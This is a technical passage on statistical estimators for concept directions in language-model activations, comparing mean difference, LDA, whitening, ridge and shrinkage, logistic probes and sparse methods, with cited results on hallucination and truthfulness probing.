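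Logistic regression recovers the discriminant direction under a stronger assumption, that both classes are normal with the same covariance. The log odds of the label are then exactly ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹h plus a constant. Logistic regression models the log odds as a linear function of h, so with unlimited data its weights converge to Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. The two directions can differ for other distributions. They can also differ on small samples that a plane separates, where a logistic probe approaches the plane with the widest margin as its penalty vanishes. Sadeghi and Becker therefore limit their conclusions to directions computed from the formula and exclude trained probes.

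### Whitening, step by step

The substitution in Fisher's proof is a change of coordinates, and people often carry it out on the activations themselves. It takes four steps:

1. Subtract the mean from every activation.
2. Rotate to the principal axes, the perpendicular directions in which the coordinates are uncorrelated.
3. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.
4. Rotate back to the original axes.

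The four steps together multiply the centred activation by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the covariance the identity. This is called ZCA whitening, or sphering. Stopping after step 3 is PCA whitening. Cholesky whitening uses a triangular matrix. It changes only the scale of the first coordinate and removes from each later coordinate what the earlier ones predict, so the result depends on the order of the coordinates. Every whitening matrix A satisfies AᵀA = Σ⁻¹, so any two differ only by a rotation or reflection, and ZCA is the one that moves the data least in mean square.

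If the two classes have the same covariance, whitening with Σ_W makes both spherical. The difference between their means becomes q = Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ, which has length D. In whitened coordinates, q is both the displacement between the means and the best linear detector. In the original coordinates, the displacement is Δμ and the detector is Σ_W^(−1)Δμ, and these generally point in different directions.

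The score of a whitened activation is qᵀ(Σ_W^(−1/2)h) = (Σ_W^(−1/2)q)ᵀh. This is a linear functional of the original activation h, with weights Σ_W^(−1/2)q = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, the linear discriminant.

**As a displacement.** Moving the whitened activation by q moves the original by Σ_W^(1/2)q = Δμ, the mean difference.

Someone who skips the conversion and applies q to raw activations is using neither. In the example the outcome then depends on which whitening they happened to choose:

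| Whitening | Whitened mean difference | Angle from v if unconverted | AUROC on raw activations if unconverted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZCA | (1.45, −0.73) | 27° | 0.85 |
| PCA | (0.29, 1.60) | 80° | 0.53 |
| Cholesky | (0.77, −1.43) | 62° | 0.63 |

All three vectors have length 1.63, and after conversion they give the same discriminant and the same displacement. The ZCA vector does passably without conversion because ZCA keeps the new axes close to the old ones. This also helps when interpreting whitened coordinates one at a time. Clark and colleagues trained classifiers to tell T-shaped from L-shaped blocks in 8 × 8 images with smoothed noise backgrounds, and tested whether 16 attribution methods highlighted the pixels of the blocks. Correlated backgrounds made the highlighting worse. ZCA and two closely related methods restored it almost to its level with uncorrelated noise, and Cholesky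 whitening helped less.

The choice of covariance for whitening also matters. The total covariance Σ_h can be estimated without labels from any large collection of activations of the same kind. But it includes the distance between the classes, so whitening with it shrinks that distance too. With classes of equal size, the whitened means can never be more than 2 apart, however well the concept separates. The choice makes no difference for a converted detector, since Σ_h⁻¹Δμ and Σ_W⁻¹Δμ are parallel. It does change the unconverted vectors. In the example, ZCA with Σ_h gives a direction 25° from v instead of 27°.

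### What whitening does to a trained probe

The discriminant gives the same scores whether or not one whitens the activations first. Any invertible change of coordinates h → Ah turns Σ_W⁻¹Δμ into A⁻ᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ, which is how a linear functional should transform, so the ranking doesn't depend on the units of the coordinates. The mean difference used as a score lacks this property, and so does a classifier with a penalty on ‖w‖², because the penalty depends on Euclidean length.

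Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show which features that penalty favours. If q_k is the weight on the k-th whitened coordinate and λ_k is the variance along the k-th principal axis, then ‖w‖² = Σ_k q_k²/λ_k. A given q_k adds less to the penalty when λ_k is large, so the penalty biases the probe toward high-variance features, even when a lower-variance feature predicts the label better. Whitening before fitting removes this bias.

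Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples, each with a core feature that follows the label closely, a spurious feature five times as large, and noise in the remaining coordinates. The spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in training but only half the time at test. Probes fitted to whitened data were nearly perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples, and still beat ordinary probes by a wide margin when there were more. The researchers also report gains on standard benchmarks for spurious correlations.

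They prove what weights the whitened probe approaches as the data grow, and on the two informative features these turn out to be the least-squares weights. So in this setting whitening pulls a widest-margin classifier toward the discriminant. The formula also indicates when whitening will not help. Let σ² be the noise variance of both features, relative to a signal of ±1, and ρ the correlation between the label and the spurious attribute. The spurious attribute then moves the score

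ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²)

times as much as the label does through the core feature. With the simulation's values, σ² = 0.01 and ρ = 0.8, that is 2%. With σ² = 1 it is 59%. Whitening stops a probe from preferring a feature for its size, but a noisy core feature still leaves a good statistical reason to use the spurious one.

### Removing correlations by shuffling

Neuroscientists isolate what correlations between neurons contribute by shuffling each coordinate's values among the examples within each class, using a separate shuffle for each coordinate. Each artificial example then combines values from different real examples. This preserves the class means and the variance of each coordinate but removes the within-class correlations, apart from chance ones in a small sample.

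Fitting a discriminant or a least-squares regression to the shuffled data gives, up to scale and sampling noise,

w_i = Δμ_i / σ_i²,

where σ_i² is the within-class variance of coordinate i. This is diagonal LDA, which keeps the diagonal of Σ_W and sets the rest to zero. One can compute it directly without shuffling anything. Fitting a probe to both versions of the data is still a handy test, because the drop in AUROC on real held-out activations shows how much the original probe gained from correlations between coordinates.

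Whether diagonal LDA recovers the concept's displacement, as is sometimes claimed, depends on the axes. It does in the example because Δμ is (1, 0), and dividing each entry by a variance doesn't change its direction. If we rotate the whole example by 45°, v becomes (0.71, 0.71), the variances along the two axes become 0.33 and 4.17, and diagonal LDA ends up 40° from v. Its AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.85 even though the geometry of the two clouds is the same, while full LDA scores 0.87 in both positions. Diagonal LDA points in the same direction as the mean difference only when all the coordinates with a nonzero Δμ_i have the same variance. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing a mean difference gives a direction that also depends on the axes, because it leaves the correlations in place.

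### The causal inner product

Yao and colleagues prove that converting functionals into displacements requires an inner product or some similar choice, because in two or more dimensions the only rule that stays consistent under every invertible change of coordinates sends every functional to zero. Whitening by activations is one way to choose an inner product. Park and colleagues (2023) instead chose one based on the model's vocabulary.

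One argument for covariance correction concerns the last layer of a language model, where the activation is a vector λ. Each token y has an output vector γ(y), and the model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λᵀγ(y)). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves these probabilities unchanged. Since the training objective depends only on the probabilities, training gives no reason to think that Euclidean angles between these vectors are meaningful.

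A concept such as male or female has two vectors in this setting:

- The reading vector γ̄ is the common direction of differences between output vectors, such as γ("queen") − γ("king"). For a given pair of words, λᵀγ̄ is proportional to the log odds of one against the other.
- The steering vector λ̄ is a difference between activations, such as the one for "She is the" minus the one for "He is the". Adding it changes the gender of the next word and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

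Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as language and gender can. A causal inner product makes the reading vectors of all such pairs perpendicular. If M is its matrix, and there are enough separable concepts to span the space, then λ̄ ∝ Mγ̄. Each vector then determines the other up to scale, which is the unification the paper claims.

To find M, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man. The assumption still leaves d numbers in M undetermined. They set these to 1, which they say they have no principle for, and get M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ and

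λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄.

They tested this in LLaMA-2-7B on 27 concepts, estimating each γ̄ as the mean difference over word pairs. Most concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, and related ones, such as the verb forms, formed visible blocks in the matrix of inner products. For the prompt "Long live the", adding the computed λ̄ for male to female made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the largest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. Plots showed that adding the same vector barely changed the log odds between "king" and "King".

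### A discriminant for hierarchical concepts

Word pairs don't exist for a concept like "is an animal". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimate a vector for such a concept from a list of words that have the attribute. They first whiten all output vectors with the vocabulary covariance, g = Cov(γ)^(−1/2)(γ − E[γ]). Then they compute

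w ∝ Cov(g_w)⁻¹E(g_w),

where g_w is the whitened vector of a random word from the list, and they scale the result so that its length equals the average projection of the listed words. This is a discriminant with one class. Centring puts the average of the vocabulary at zero, so E(g_w) is the difference between the listed words and the vocabulary as a whole, and the covariance comes from the listed words alone. They want little scatter because their theory predicts that every animal word has the same projection: if "dog" had a larger one than "cat", pushing toward animals would also push toward dogs. (The lists are shorter than the vectors, so they use a shrunken covariance.)

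In Gemma-2B they did this for 593 groups of nouns from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words in a group, held-out words projected close to 1 on their group's vector, and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among words, the held-out projections dropped to about 0. Adding the plant-to-animal vector changed the log odds between plants and animals by 5.1 on average, and the log odds between mammals and reptiles by −0.06.

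The paper's main claim is that hierarchy appears as right angles, for example between the animal vector and the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers, objects that whitening makes nearly everything perpendicular. With the original code, words for joy scattered around zero on the sadness direction, where one would expect negative values. Random lists ("toaster", "penguin", "cactus") and untrained output vectors gave the same result. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all its vectors exactly perpendicular. Even without whitening, two random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.02.

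Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this. The right angles persisted when they shuffled the output vectors, because every mammal is also on the animal list. When they estimated the two vectors from separate random samples of words, the right angles remained in the real model, but the cosines in the shuffled one moved to near −0.2. That control and the held-out projections are much better evidence than the right angles alone. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

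### From vocabulary covariance to activation covariance

The formula λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ does not justify steering with Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, even though it looks like LDA, an inverse covariance times a difference of means.

The main obstacle is that the two inverse covariances convert in opposite directions. An output vector γ is a functional on activations, since the model uses it only in λᵀγ, so multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns a functional into a displacement. Multiplying by the inverse activation covariance Σ_W⁻¹ instead turns the displacement Δμ into a functional. Converting a functional to a displacement with activation covariance requires multiplying by the covariance itself, as in Haufe's patterns, and for LDA this gives back Δμ. The two methods would agree in general only if activation covariance were proportional to the inverse of vocabulary covariance, which nothing in the theory implies.

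The statistical assumption doesn't transfer either. Park and colleagues stress that it concerns words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text, which is where activations come from. In addition, most steering takes place in the middle layers, but according to the 2024 paper, its whitening "only works for the final layer representation".

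Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, try to carry the vocabulary's geometry over to activations. They want to handle concepts like truthfulness, which no pair of single words captures. They take the activation differences δ_i between paired prompts, map them with Cov(γ)^(1/2), scale each to length 1, average them and map the average back. The power is +½ and not −½ because activations transform inversely to output vectors. Mapping back cancels the matrix everywhere except in the scaling, so the result is

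Σ_i δ_i / ‖Cov(γ)^(1/2)δ_i‖,

a mean difference that counts some pairs more than others. Vocabulary whitening, properly converted, changes the weights of the pairs and applies no inverse covariance to the direction.

By 2026 the group behind the causal inner product had moved away from a fixed covariance. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues point out that the earlier evidence consisted of log odds, and that the log odds between two words can stay constant while the probabilities of both change a great deal. Their newer method, dual steering, starts from a probe β and takes small steps Δλ that solve

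Cov(γ | λ)·Δλ = ε·β,

where ε is a small step size and the covariance weights each output vector by its current probability. The correction thus changes with the context and along the way. In Gemma-3-4B and an image–text model, this disturbed unrelated outputs less than adding the same vector directly. Direct addition came closest to matching it when the vector was a plain mean difference of activations. For several concepts it then kept the total probability of the concept's word pairs steady, although it still reshuffled the ranking of other outputs more than dual steering did.

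## The case for regularization when examples are scarce

In the two-dimensional example the discriminant reaches an AUROC of 0.87, but only because it uses the true within-class covariance. With real activations one has to estimate Σ_W from n labelled examples, usually by the pooled sample covariance

S = 1/(n − 2) · Σ_i (h_i − m_i)(h_i − m_i)ᵀ,

where m_i is the average activation of the examples that share example i's label. Fisher's derivation says nothing about what happens when S takes the place of Σ_W. If n is not much larger than d, the result can be worse than the mean difference.

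### What a small sample does to the covariance

The deviations h_i − m_i sum to zero within each class, so together they span at most n − 2 dimensions. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, S therefore has zero variance in at least 3,098 perpendicular directions, although new activations do vary in them. LDA divides by the variance in S, so it has no finite answer in those directions.

With enough examples S is invertible, but its small eigenvalues are still too small. The smallest eigenvalue of S is the lowest sample variance in any direction. In the direction with the lowest true variance, e_min, the sample variance equals e_min on average. Another direction may have a lower sample variance, so the smallest eigenvalue of S is below e_min on average. By the same argument, the largest eigenvalue is too large.

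Marchenko and Pastur worked out the size of this effect in 1967. If the true covariance is the identity and n and d are both large, the eigenvalues of S spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². With four examples per dimension, they range from 0.25 to 2.25. LDA therefore weights some directions nine times as heavily as others even though all the true variances are equal, and it gives the most weight to the directions in which the sample happened to vary least.

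Whitening uses the same kind of matrix, and errors in the eigenvectors add to the trouble. Boudjemaa, Kalle and colleagues (2025), in *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime*, study round clouds with different centres, so that a few directions have extra variance. Suppose one of these has variance (1 + ℓ)σ², where σ² is the variance everywhere else, and let c = d/n. For large n and d, the squared cosine between the sample eigenvector and the true one is

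(ℓ² − c) / (ℓ(ℓ + c)) if ℓ > √c, and 0 otherwise.

Above that threshold, the sample eigenvalue is too large by a factor of 1 + c/ℓ. With as many examples as dimensions and ℓ = 2, the eigenvalue is 50% too large and the squared cosine is 0.5. Whitening with the true covariance would make the cloud centres perpendicular. In a simulation with 5,000 examples in 500 dimensions, whitening with the sample covariance did not, and over a range of noise levels it put both centres on one line. Boudjemaa and colleagues derive a correction that restores the right angles in the limit. It assumes noise of equal variance in all directions, so it doesn't directly apply to anisotropic activations.

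### Ignoring the correlations

A drastic remedy is to leave out the correlations altogether. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher’s linear discriminant function, ‘naive Bayes’, and some alternatives*, compared two rules for normal classes with a common covariance:

- the pseudo-inverse rule, which is LDA with the nonzero eigenvalues of S inverted and zero weight on all other directions;
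- the independence rule, also called naive Bayes, which is diagonal LDA.

They looked at the worst case over problems in which the distance D between the classes is at least c, the eigenvalues of the covariance stay within fixed bounds, and the later coordinates of the class means are small. If d/n grows without limit, the worst-case error rate of the pseudo-inverse rule tends to ½, the same as guessing. To prove this, it is enough to consider the identity covariance. In that case, the examples' deviations from their class means span a random subspace that contains only about n/d of the mean difference's squared length, and the pseudo-inverse rule discards the rest.

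The independence rule only needs n to grow faster than log d. Its worst-case error rate then stays at or below

Φ(−c·√K/(1 + K))

in the limit, where K is the largest possible ratio between the extreme eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. With the true means and covariance the rate would be Φ(−c/2), so the independence rule keeps at least 2√K/(1 + K) of the best possible margin. (The same expression bounds the angle between Δμ and the discriminant, since both bounds come from one inequality.) For a set of leukaemia gene measurements, Bickel and Levina put K at roughly 30. At that value, if the best rule errs on 1% of cases, the independence rule errs on at most 21%. On the leukaemia data it did much better than LDA.

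This guarantee may be weak for activations. If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.1 and d = 4,096, then K is 456 and the bound is close to the error rate of guessing. The guarantee also relies on accurate class means. Fan and Fan showed that errors in the estimated means can accumulate over many coordinates until even the independence rule does no better than chance. Ignoring correlations also adds error that more data can't remove. According to *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010), the independence rule matches LDA only when the mean difference, in standardized coordinates, is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix. In one of the paper's examples, the independence rule has an error rate of 30.9% and LDA has 6.7%, even though both use the true means and covariance.

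### The ridge family

Regularization keeps the correlations but trusts them less. The ridge family is

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, with λ > 0,

where in practice S stands in for Σ_W. The added λI makes the matrix invertible whatever the number of examples. To see its effect, let q_k be the perpendicular unit eigenvectors of the covariance, e_k the variance along q_k, and c_k = q_kᵀΔμ the component of the mean difference along it. Each q_k is also an eigenvector of Σ_W + λI, with eigenvalue e_k + λ, so

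w_λ = Σ_k c_k/(e_k + λ) · q_k.

Multiplying the weights by λ gives c_k · λ/(e_k + λ) and doesn't change the direction. Components with variance far below λ keep nearly their full size, while those with variance far above λ shrink by a factor of about e_k/λ. The estimator corrects for the large variances, which we can estimate fairly well even from a modest sample, and treats all variances well below λ as if they were equal.

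Both ends of the family follow from these weights. As λ grows without limit, every factor λ/(e_k + λ) tends to 1, and the direction tends to that of Δμ. As λ falls to zero, an invertible covariance gives LDA. With a singular covariance, λ/(e_k + λ) tends to 0 wherever e_k is positive but equals 1 wherever e_k is zero. What remains is

(I − P)Δμ,

where P projects onto the span of the within-class deviations. This is the part of the mean difference that the pseudo-inverse rule discards. Because it is perpendicular to every deviation, all training examples with the same label get exactly the same score. If the vector isn't zero, it separates the training set perfectly with no scatter at all, which says nothing about how new activations will scatter.

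In the two-dimensional example, the variances are 4.25 and 0.25, and their average is 2.25. Setting λ to that average gives a direction 21° from v with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the mean difference and 0.87 for the discriminant. With the true covariance, any positive λ lowers the AUROC, so the only reason to regularize for detection is error in the estimates.

### How much to shrink

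A value of λ means nothing until one compares it with the variances. Sadeghi and Becker express it in units of the average within-class variance, τ = tr(Σ_W)/d, which is about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. Since

Σ_W + λI ∝ (1 − s)·Σ_W + s·τI, with s = λ/(λ + τ),

the ridge family is the same as shrinkage toward a round cloud with the same total variance. This is the linear case of the regularized discriminant analysis that Friedman proposed in 1989. At λ = τ the two matrices get equal weight. With fewer examples than dimensions, Sadeghi and Becker found that held-out AUROC for truthfulness and sentiment peaked near this point, at 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. (Steering worked best at larger λ.)

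The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses s from the data without trying several values. It minimizes the expected squared error of the shrunken matrix, summed over its entries. Let β be the expected squared error of S itself and a² the squared distance between Σ_W and the target τI. With τ held fixed, S is right on average, so the two errors add:

expected squared error = (1 − s)²·β + s²·a², which is smallest at s = β/(β + a²).

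The denominator is the expected squared distance between S and the target, which we can estimate from the sample. The method shrinks strongly when noise accounts for most of that distance. However, it sets s to make the covariance estimate accurate, and that value may not give the highest AUROC.

The direction that full shrinkage produces can depend on the software. The scikit-learn library divides each coordinate by its within-class standard deviation before shrinking, then reverses the scaling. Full shrinkage therefore gives diagonal LDA instead of the mean difference, so two people who both report "shrinkage LDA" may be shrinking toward different directions.

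Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derived the error rate of the whole ridge family when n and d are both large with a fixed ratio γ = d/n. They assume normal classes of equal size and a mean difference made up of many small, independent random effects. Let T be a randomly chosen eigenvalue of Σ_W, let a² now stand for ‖Δμ‖²/4, and let the margin m be half the distance between the average scores in units of their within-class standard deviation. The AUROC is then Φ(√2·m), and the two ends have simple formulas:

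m_LDA = a²·√(1 − γ)·E[1/T] / √(a²·E[1/T] + γ), for γ < 1,

m_Δμ = a² / √(a²·E[T] + γ·E[T²]).

The terms with γ under the long root signs come from error in estimating the means. The factor √(1 − γ) comes from error in estimating the covariance, and it shrinks LDA's margin to zero as n falls to d. The mean difference's margin has no such factor, but E[T²] makes it sensitive to a few very large variances.

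The table applies their results to a case where half the directions have variance 4.25 and the other half have variance 0.25, as in the two-dimensional example, and Δμ has length 2. The last column uses the λ that gives the highest AUROC.

| Examples per dimension | Mean difference | LDA | Best ridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | undefined | 0.66 |
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
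| 10 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Unlimited | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Regularization helps most when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. At 1.1 examples per dimension, the best λ is only about 0.1, or 4% of τ, and it raises the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.85. At ten examples per dimension, regularization makes almost no difference.

Dobriban and Wager saw the same pattern in simulations with 500 examples in 500 dimensions. When neighbouring coordinates were highly correlated, plain LDA did badly and LDA with a small positive λ did well. They also compared two problems whose covariances had similar ratios of largest to smallest eigenvalue, and on which the ideal rule had a 1% error rate. The ridge family did far worse on one than on the other, so that ratio isn't enough to predict how well an estimator will do. Performance depends on the whole set of eigenvalues, which is a good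 reason to choose λ on held-out examples.

### Ridge logistic regression

Many people regularize a logistic regression by adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to its average loss, which doesn't require a covariance matrix. A strong penalty again brings the direction of w close to the mean difference, because it keeps w near zero. There the average loss changes by about −π(1 − π)Δμᵀw, so the penalized loss is smallest at about w = π(1 − π)Δμ/λ.

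A very weak penalty gives a different direction from a strong one. If a plane separates the classes, as it usually does when examples are scarce, making w longer always lowers the loss, so there is no finite solution without a penalty. With a very weak penalty, w becomes long and the examples closest to the plane contribute almost all of the loss. Minimizing the loss then keeps those examples as far from the plane as possible, which gives the maximum-margin direction of an SVM. This direction depends on a few borderline examples, whereas (I − P)Δμ gives all examples of a class the same score.

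In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the penalty matters. Their method, also called RAPTOR, is ordinary ridge logistic regression with λ chosen on validation data separately for each model, layer and concept. They compared it with four alternatives on six language models and six datasets, including film-review sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

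| Method | Average over layers | Best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | 74.7 | 82.7 |
| Logistic regression, fixed weak penalty | 78.3 | 83.6 |
| GCS, a distribution over directions | 78.5 | 84.9 |
| xRFM, a nonlinear method | 81.9 | 86.4 |
| Ridge logistic regression, tuned penalty | 81.9 | 86.6 |

Tuning a single number raised accuracy by about three points over the fixed penalty and matched a much slower nonlinear method. The mean difference may look slightly worse on accuracy than it would on AUROC, because accuracy also depends on the threshold, which Gao and colleagues set midway between the class means.

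They also measured how stable the directions were. They dropped a random 20% of the examples, estimated the direction again, repeated this 20 times and averaged the absolute cosines between the resulting directions. In the median setting, the average over layers was 0.90 for the tuned penalty and 0.81 for the fixed one. The mean difference and GCS were even more stable. Directions from fresh data would agree less, because any two of these samples share most of their examples, and a stable direction can still represent a confound instead of the intended concept.

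Their theory explains why accuracy and stability go together. It assumes normal inputs with equal variance in all directions and labels from a logistic model with a true direction. As n and d grow in a fixed ratio, the learned weights split into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ perpendicular to it. Their cosine with the true direction is α/√(α² + σ²). The perpendicular parts of two probes trained on independent samples are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between the probes is about α²/(α² + σ²), the square of the first cosine. The penalty sets the balance between α and σ. The model leaves out anisotropy, which limits how well it applies to real activations. Its prediction that accuracy depends mainly on n/d still held fairly well across 12 tests on subsampled activations, with a median rank correlation of 0.86 at the best-fitting penalty.

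Gao and colleagues report a 100% success rate for steering with these directions, but they counted a success when the probe's own score reached a target, after computing the push needed to reach it. In a better test, a language model judged 300 steered texts about films. RAPTOR's directions produced stronger sentiment than GCS's, with comparable text quality. That test did not include the mean difference.

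### Two studies of hallucination detection

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared estimators for telling factual answers from hallucinated ones, meaning fluent but false. They used prepared answers of both kinds from three datasets and three models with seven to eight billion parameters, and read the activation at the last token of the best layer. The average AUROCs were:

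| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Ridge logistic regression | 0.952 |
| Ridge logistic regression after ZCA whitening | 0.790 |

Shrinkage LDA closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference and ridge logistic regression, so most of that gap is due to covariance. Each probe trained on four fifths of a dataset of 4,135 to 20,000 examples, in about 4,000 dimensions. This gives roughly 0.8 to 4 examples per dimension, the range where regularization should in theory help most. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a penalty 1,000 times stronger than the usual default raised the AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. With 200 examples or fewer, a three-dimensional method whose first component is the mean difference beat logistic regression in the full space.

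The poor result after whitening is consistent with how a ridge penalty works. The penalty pulls a probe toward the mean difference in the coordinates used for fitting. In whitened coordinates, the mean difference gives the same scores as LDA, so a stronger penalty moves the probe toward LDA, which fails on small samples. Holstege and colleagues found large gains from whitening, but their probes were close to perfect only when there were more examples than noise coordinates.

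The paper's title overstates what these numbers show. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear predictor beats a constant guess once the class means are equal. Lee and colleagues argue that the signal is essentially a mean shift because removing the mean difference from the activations lowers detection to 0.499, but this is weak evidence because it would happen with any concept. A small neural network did no better than ridge logistic regression, with differences of at most 0.002, which is better evidence for their claim.

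The directions also transferred poorly. Mean differences from different datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12. In a pilot with 817 examples, a probe on prepared answers scored 0.943, but the mean difference from those answers scored 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tested whether the covariance still explains the gap when data are plentiful. They sampled up to 32 answers to each of 20,000 trivia questions from three models with two to three billion parameters, and trained on 643,000 to 1.22 million activations, or 280 to 600 per dimension. Going from 20,000 examples to the full set raised LDA's test AUROC by 0.054 in Llama-3.2-3B and by 0.033 in Qwen2.5-3B. On the full set, shrinkage changed almost nothing. The Ledoit–Wolf estimate of s was below 0.0001,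 and choosing s on validation data changed the test AUROC by at most 0.010.

The Ledoit–Wolf value is weaker evidence than it looks because the formula assumes independent examples. Many of these activations come from the same question, and there are only about 7 to 10 questions per dimension. The validation result doesn't have this problem, because it used separate questions. Full shrinkage to diagonal LDA lowered the validation AUROC from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65, so the correlations are worth keeping with this much data.

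Small neural networks still beat LDA by 0.05 to 0.10 on the trivia questions. The apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues may come from how the two studies labelled their data. Bhandari and colleagues appended "True" or "False" to each answer, and the probe had to detect whether that word matched the answer's correctness. This stops a probe from using the length or style of the answer, but it also makes the task hard for a linear probe. If correctness adds v to the activation and the word "True" adds u, then matching and non-matching examples both have the average (u + v)/2, so Δμ is zero. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already computed the match, while a neural network probe can compute it from the answer's correctness and the appended word. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be doing this, so the result doesn't show that correctness itself has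 a nonlinear representation.

They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to two other sets of questions. A dash marks results that were not significantly above chance.

| Model and test set | Mean difference | LDA | Ridge logistic | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, HaluEval | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PopQA | – | 0.56 | – | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
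| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

In Qwen, the mean difference beat both other linear probes on both new datasets, although it had scored only 0.54 on validation questions like those used in training. On PopQA it also beat the neural network by 0.10. This may be because a covariance estimated on trivia questions describes the scatter of other questions less well, so correcting for it can hurt. But PopQA asks about obscure and ambiguous names, and the models often replied with requests for clarification, which the automatic scoring counted as wrong. The mean difference may have been partly detecting those requests.

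## The case for sparse estimators

A ridge penalty shrinks every weight without setting any to zero. Sparse estimators make a stronger assumption, that nearly all the weights are exactly zero. If only 10 of 4,096 weights matter, there is much less to estimate from a small sample.

Sparse estimators can differ in which coefficients are mostly zero. A lasso or k-sparse probe gives nonzero weight to only a few neurons. Sparse LDA finds a discriminant vector with few nonzero entries. With a sparse autoencoder, one first learns a large dictionary of features, then builds the direction from a few of them.

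### Few neurons

The lasso version of logistic regression minimizes

average logistic loss + λ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = Σ_j |w_j|.

The squared (ridge) penalty is flat at zero, so it shrinks weights without setting them to zero. The L1 (lasso) penalty rises with slope λ on both sides of zero, so a weight stays at zero unless changing it would lower the loss faster than that. Starting from w = 0, the loss falls at the rate π(1 − π)|Δμ_j| per unit of w_j. As λ decreases from a large value, the first neuron to receive a weight is the one with the largest absolute mean difference, whereas a very strong ridge penalty gives a weight vector in the direction of Δμ.

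A k-sparse probe limits the number of neurons directly by minimizing the loss with at most k nonzero weights. Trying every set of neurons is infeasible because 4,096 neurons form about 11 billion sets of three, so people usually score each neuron separately and fit a probe to the k with the best scores.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) popularized this approach for language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They looked for single neurons, or small sets of neurons, that could predict properties of the text, such as its natural or programming language, the form of a word or a fact about a person. Some neurons seemed to respond to only one kind of context. In early layers, they also found many neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The models they studied are several generations old, but both observations still influence the debate.

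### A sparse discriminant

Witten and Tibshirani added an L1 penalty to Fisher's criterion and ignored the correlations between coordinates. In the form given by Gaynanova, Booth and Wells (2013), in *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA*, the two-class problem is to maximize

π(1 − π)(Δμᵀw)² − λ Σ_j s_j|w_j|, subject to Σ_j s_j²w_j² ≤ 1,

where s_j is the within-class standard deviation of coordinate j. Gaynanova and her co-authors show that this amounts to keeping the coordinates whose t-statistic exceeds a threshold. Without the penalty the solution is diagonal LDA.

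The method sometimes can't give a very sparse answer. If p coordinates all have Δμ_j/s_j = 1, spreading the weight evenly over k of them gives a score of k − λ√k, or √k(√k − λ), ignoring the constant π(1 − π). If λ is below √p, the score is highest with all p coordinates. If λ is above √p, every choice scores below zero and the best w is zero, so no value of λ selects only a few coordinates. *Penalized versus constrained generalized eigenvalue problems* (2014) reports that no penalty could select fewer than about 600 variables on a colon cancer dataset. Limiting ‖w‖₁ directly, instead of subtracting a penalty, removes the problem.

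Ignoring correlations is a more serious weakness, and it matters most when few coordinates carry the concept. Suppose all coordinates have variance 1 within a class, every pair has the same correlation ρ, and r of the d coordinates shift by the same amount between classes. Correlation then makes classification easier whenever ρ exceeds (r − 1)/(d − 1), according to a result that Gaynanova and colleagues take from Cochran. With r = 10 and d = 4,096, this threshold is about 0.002.

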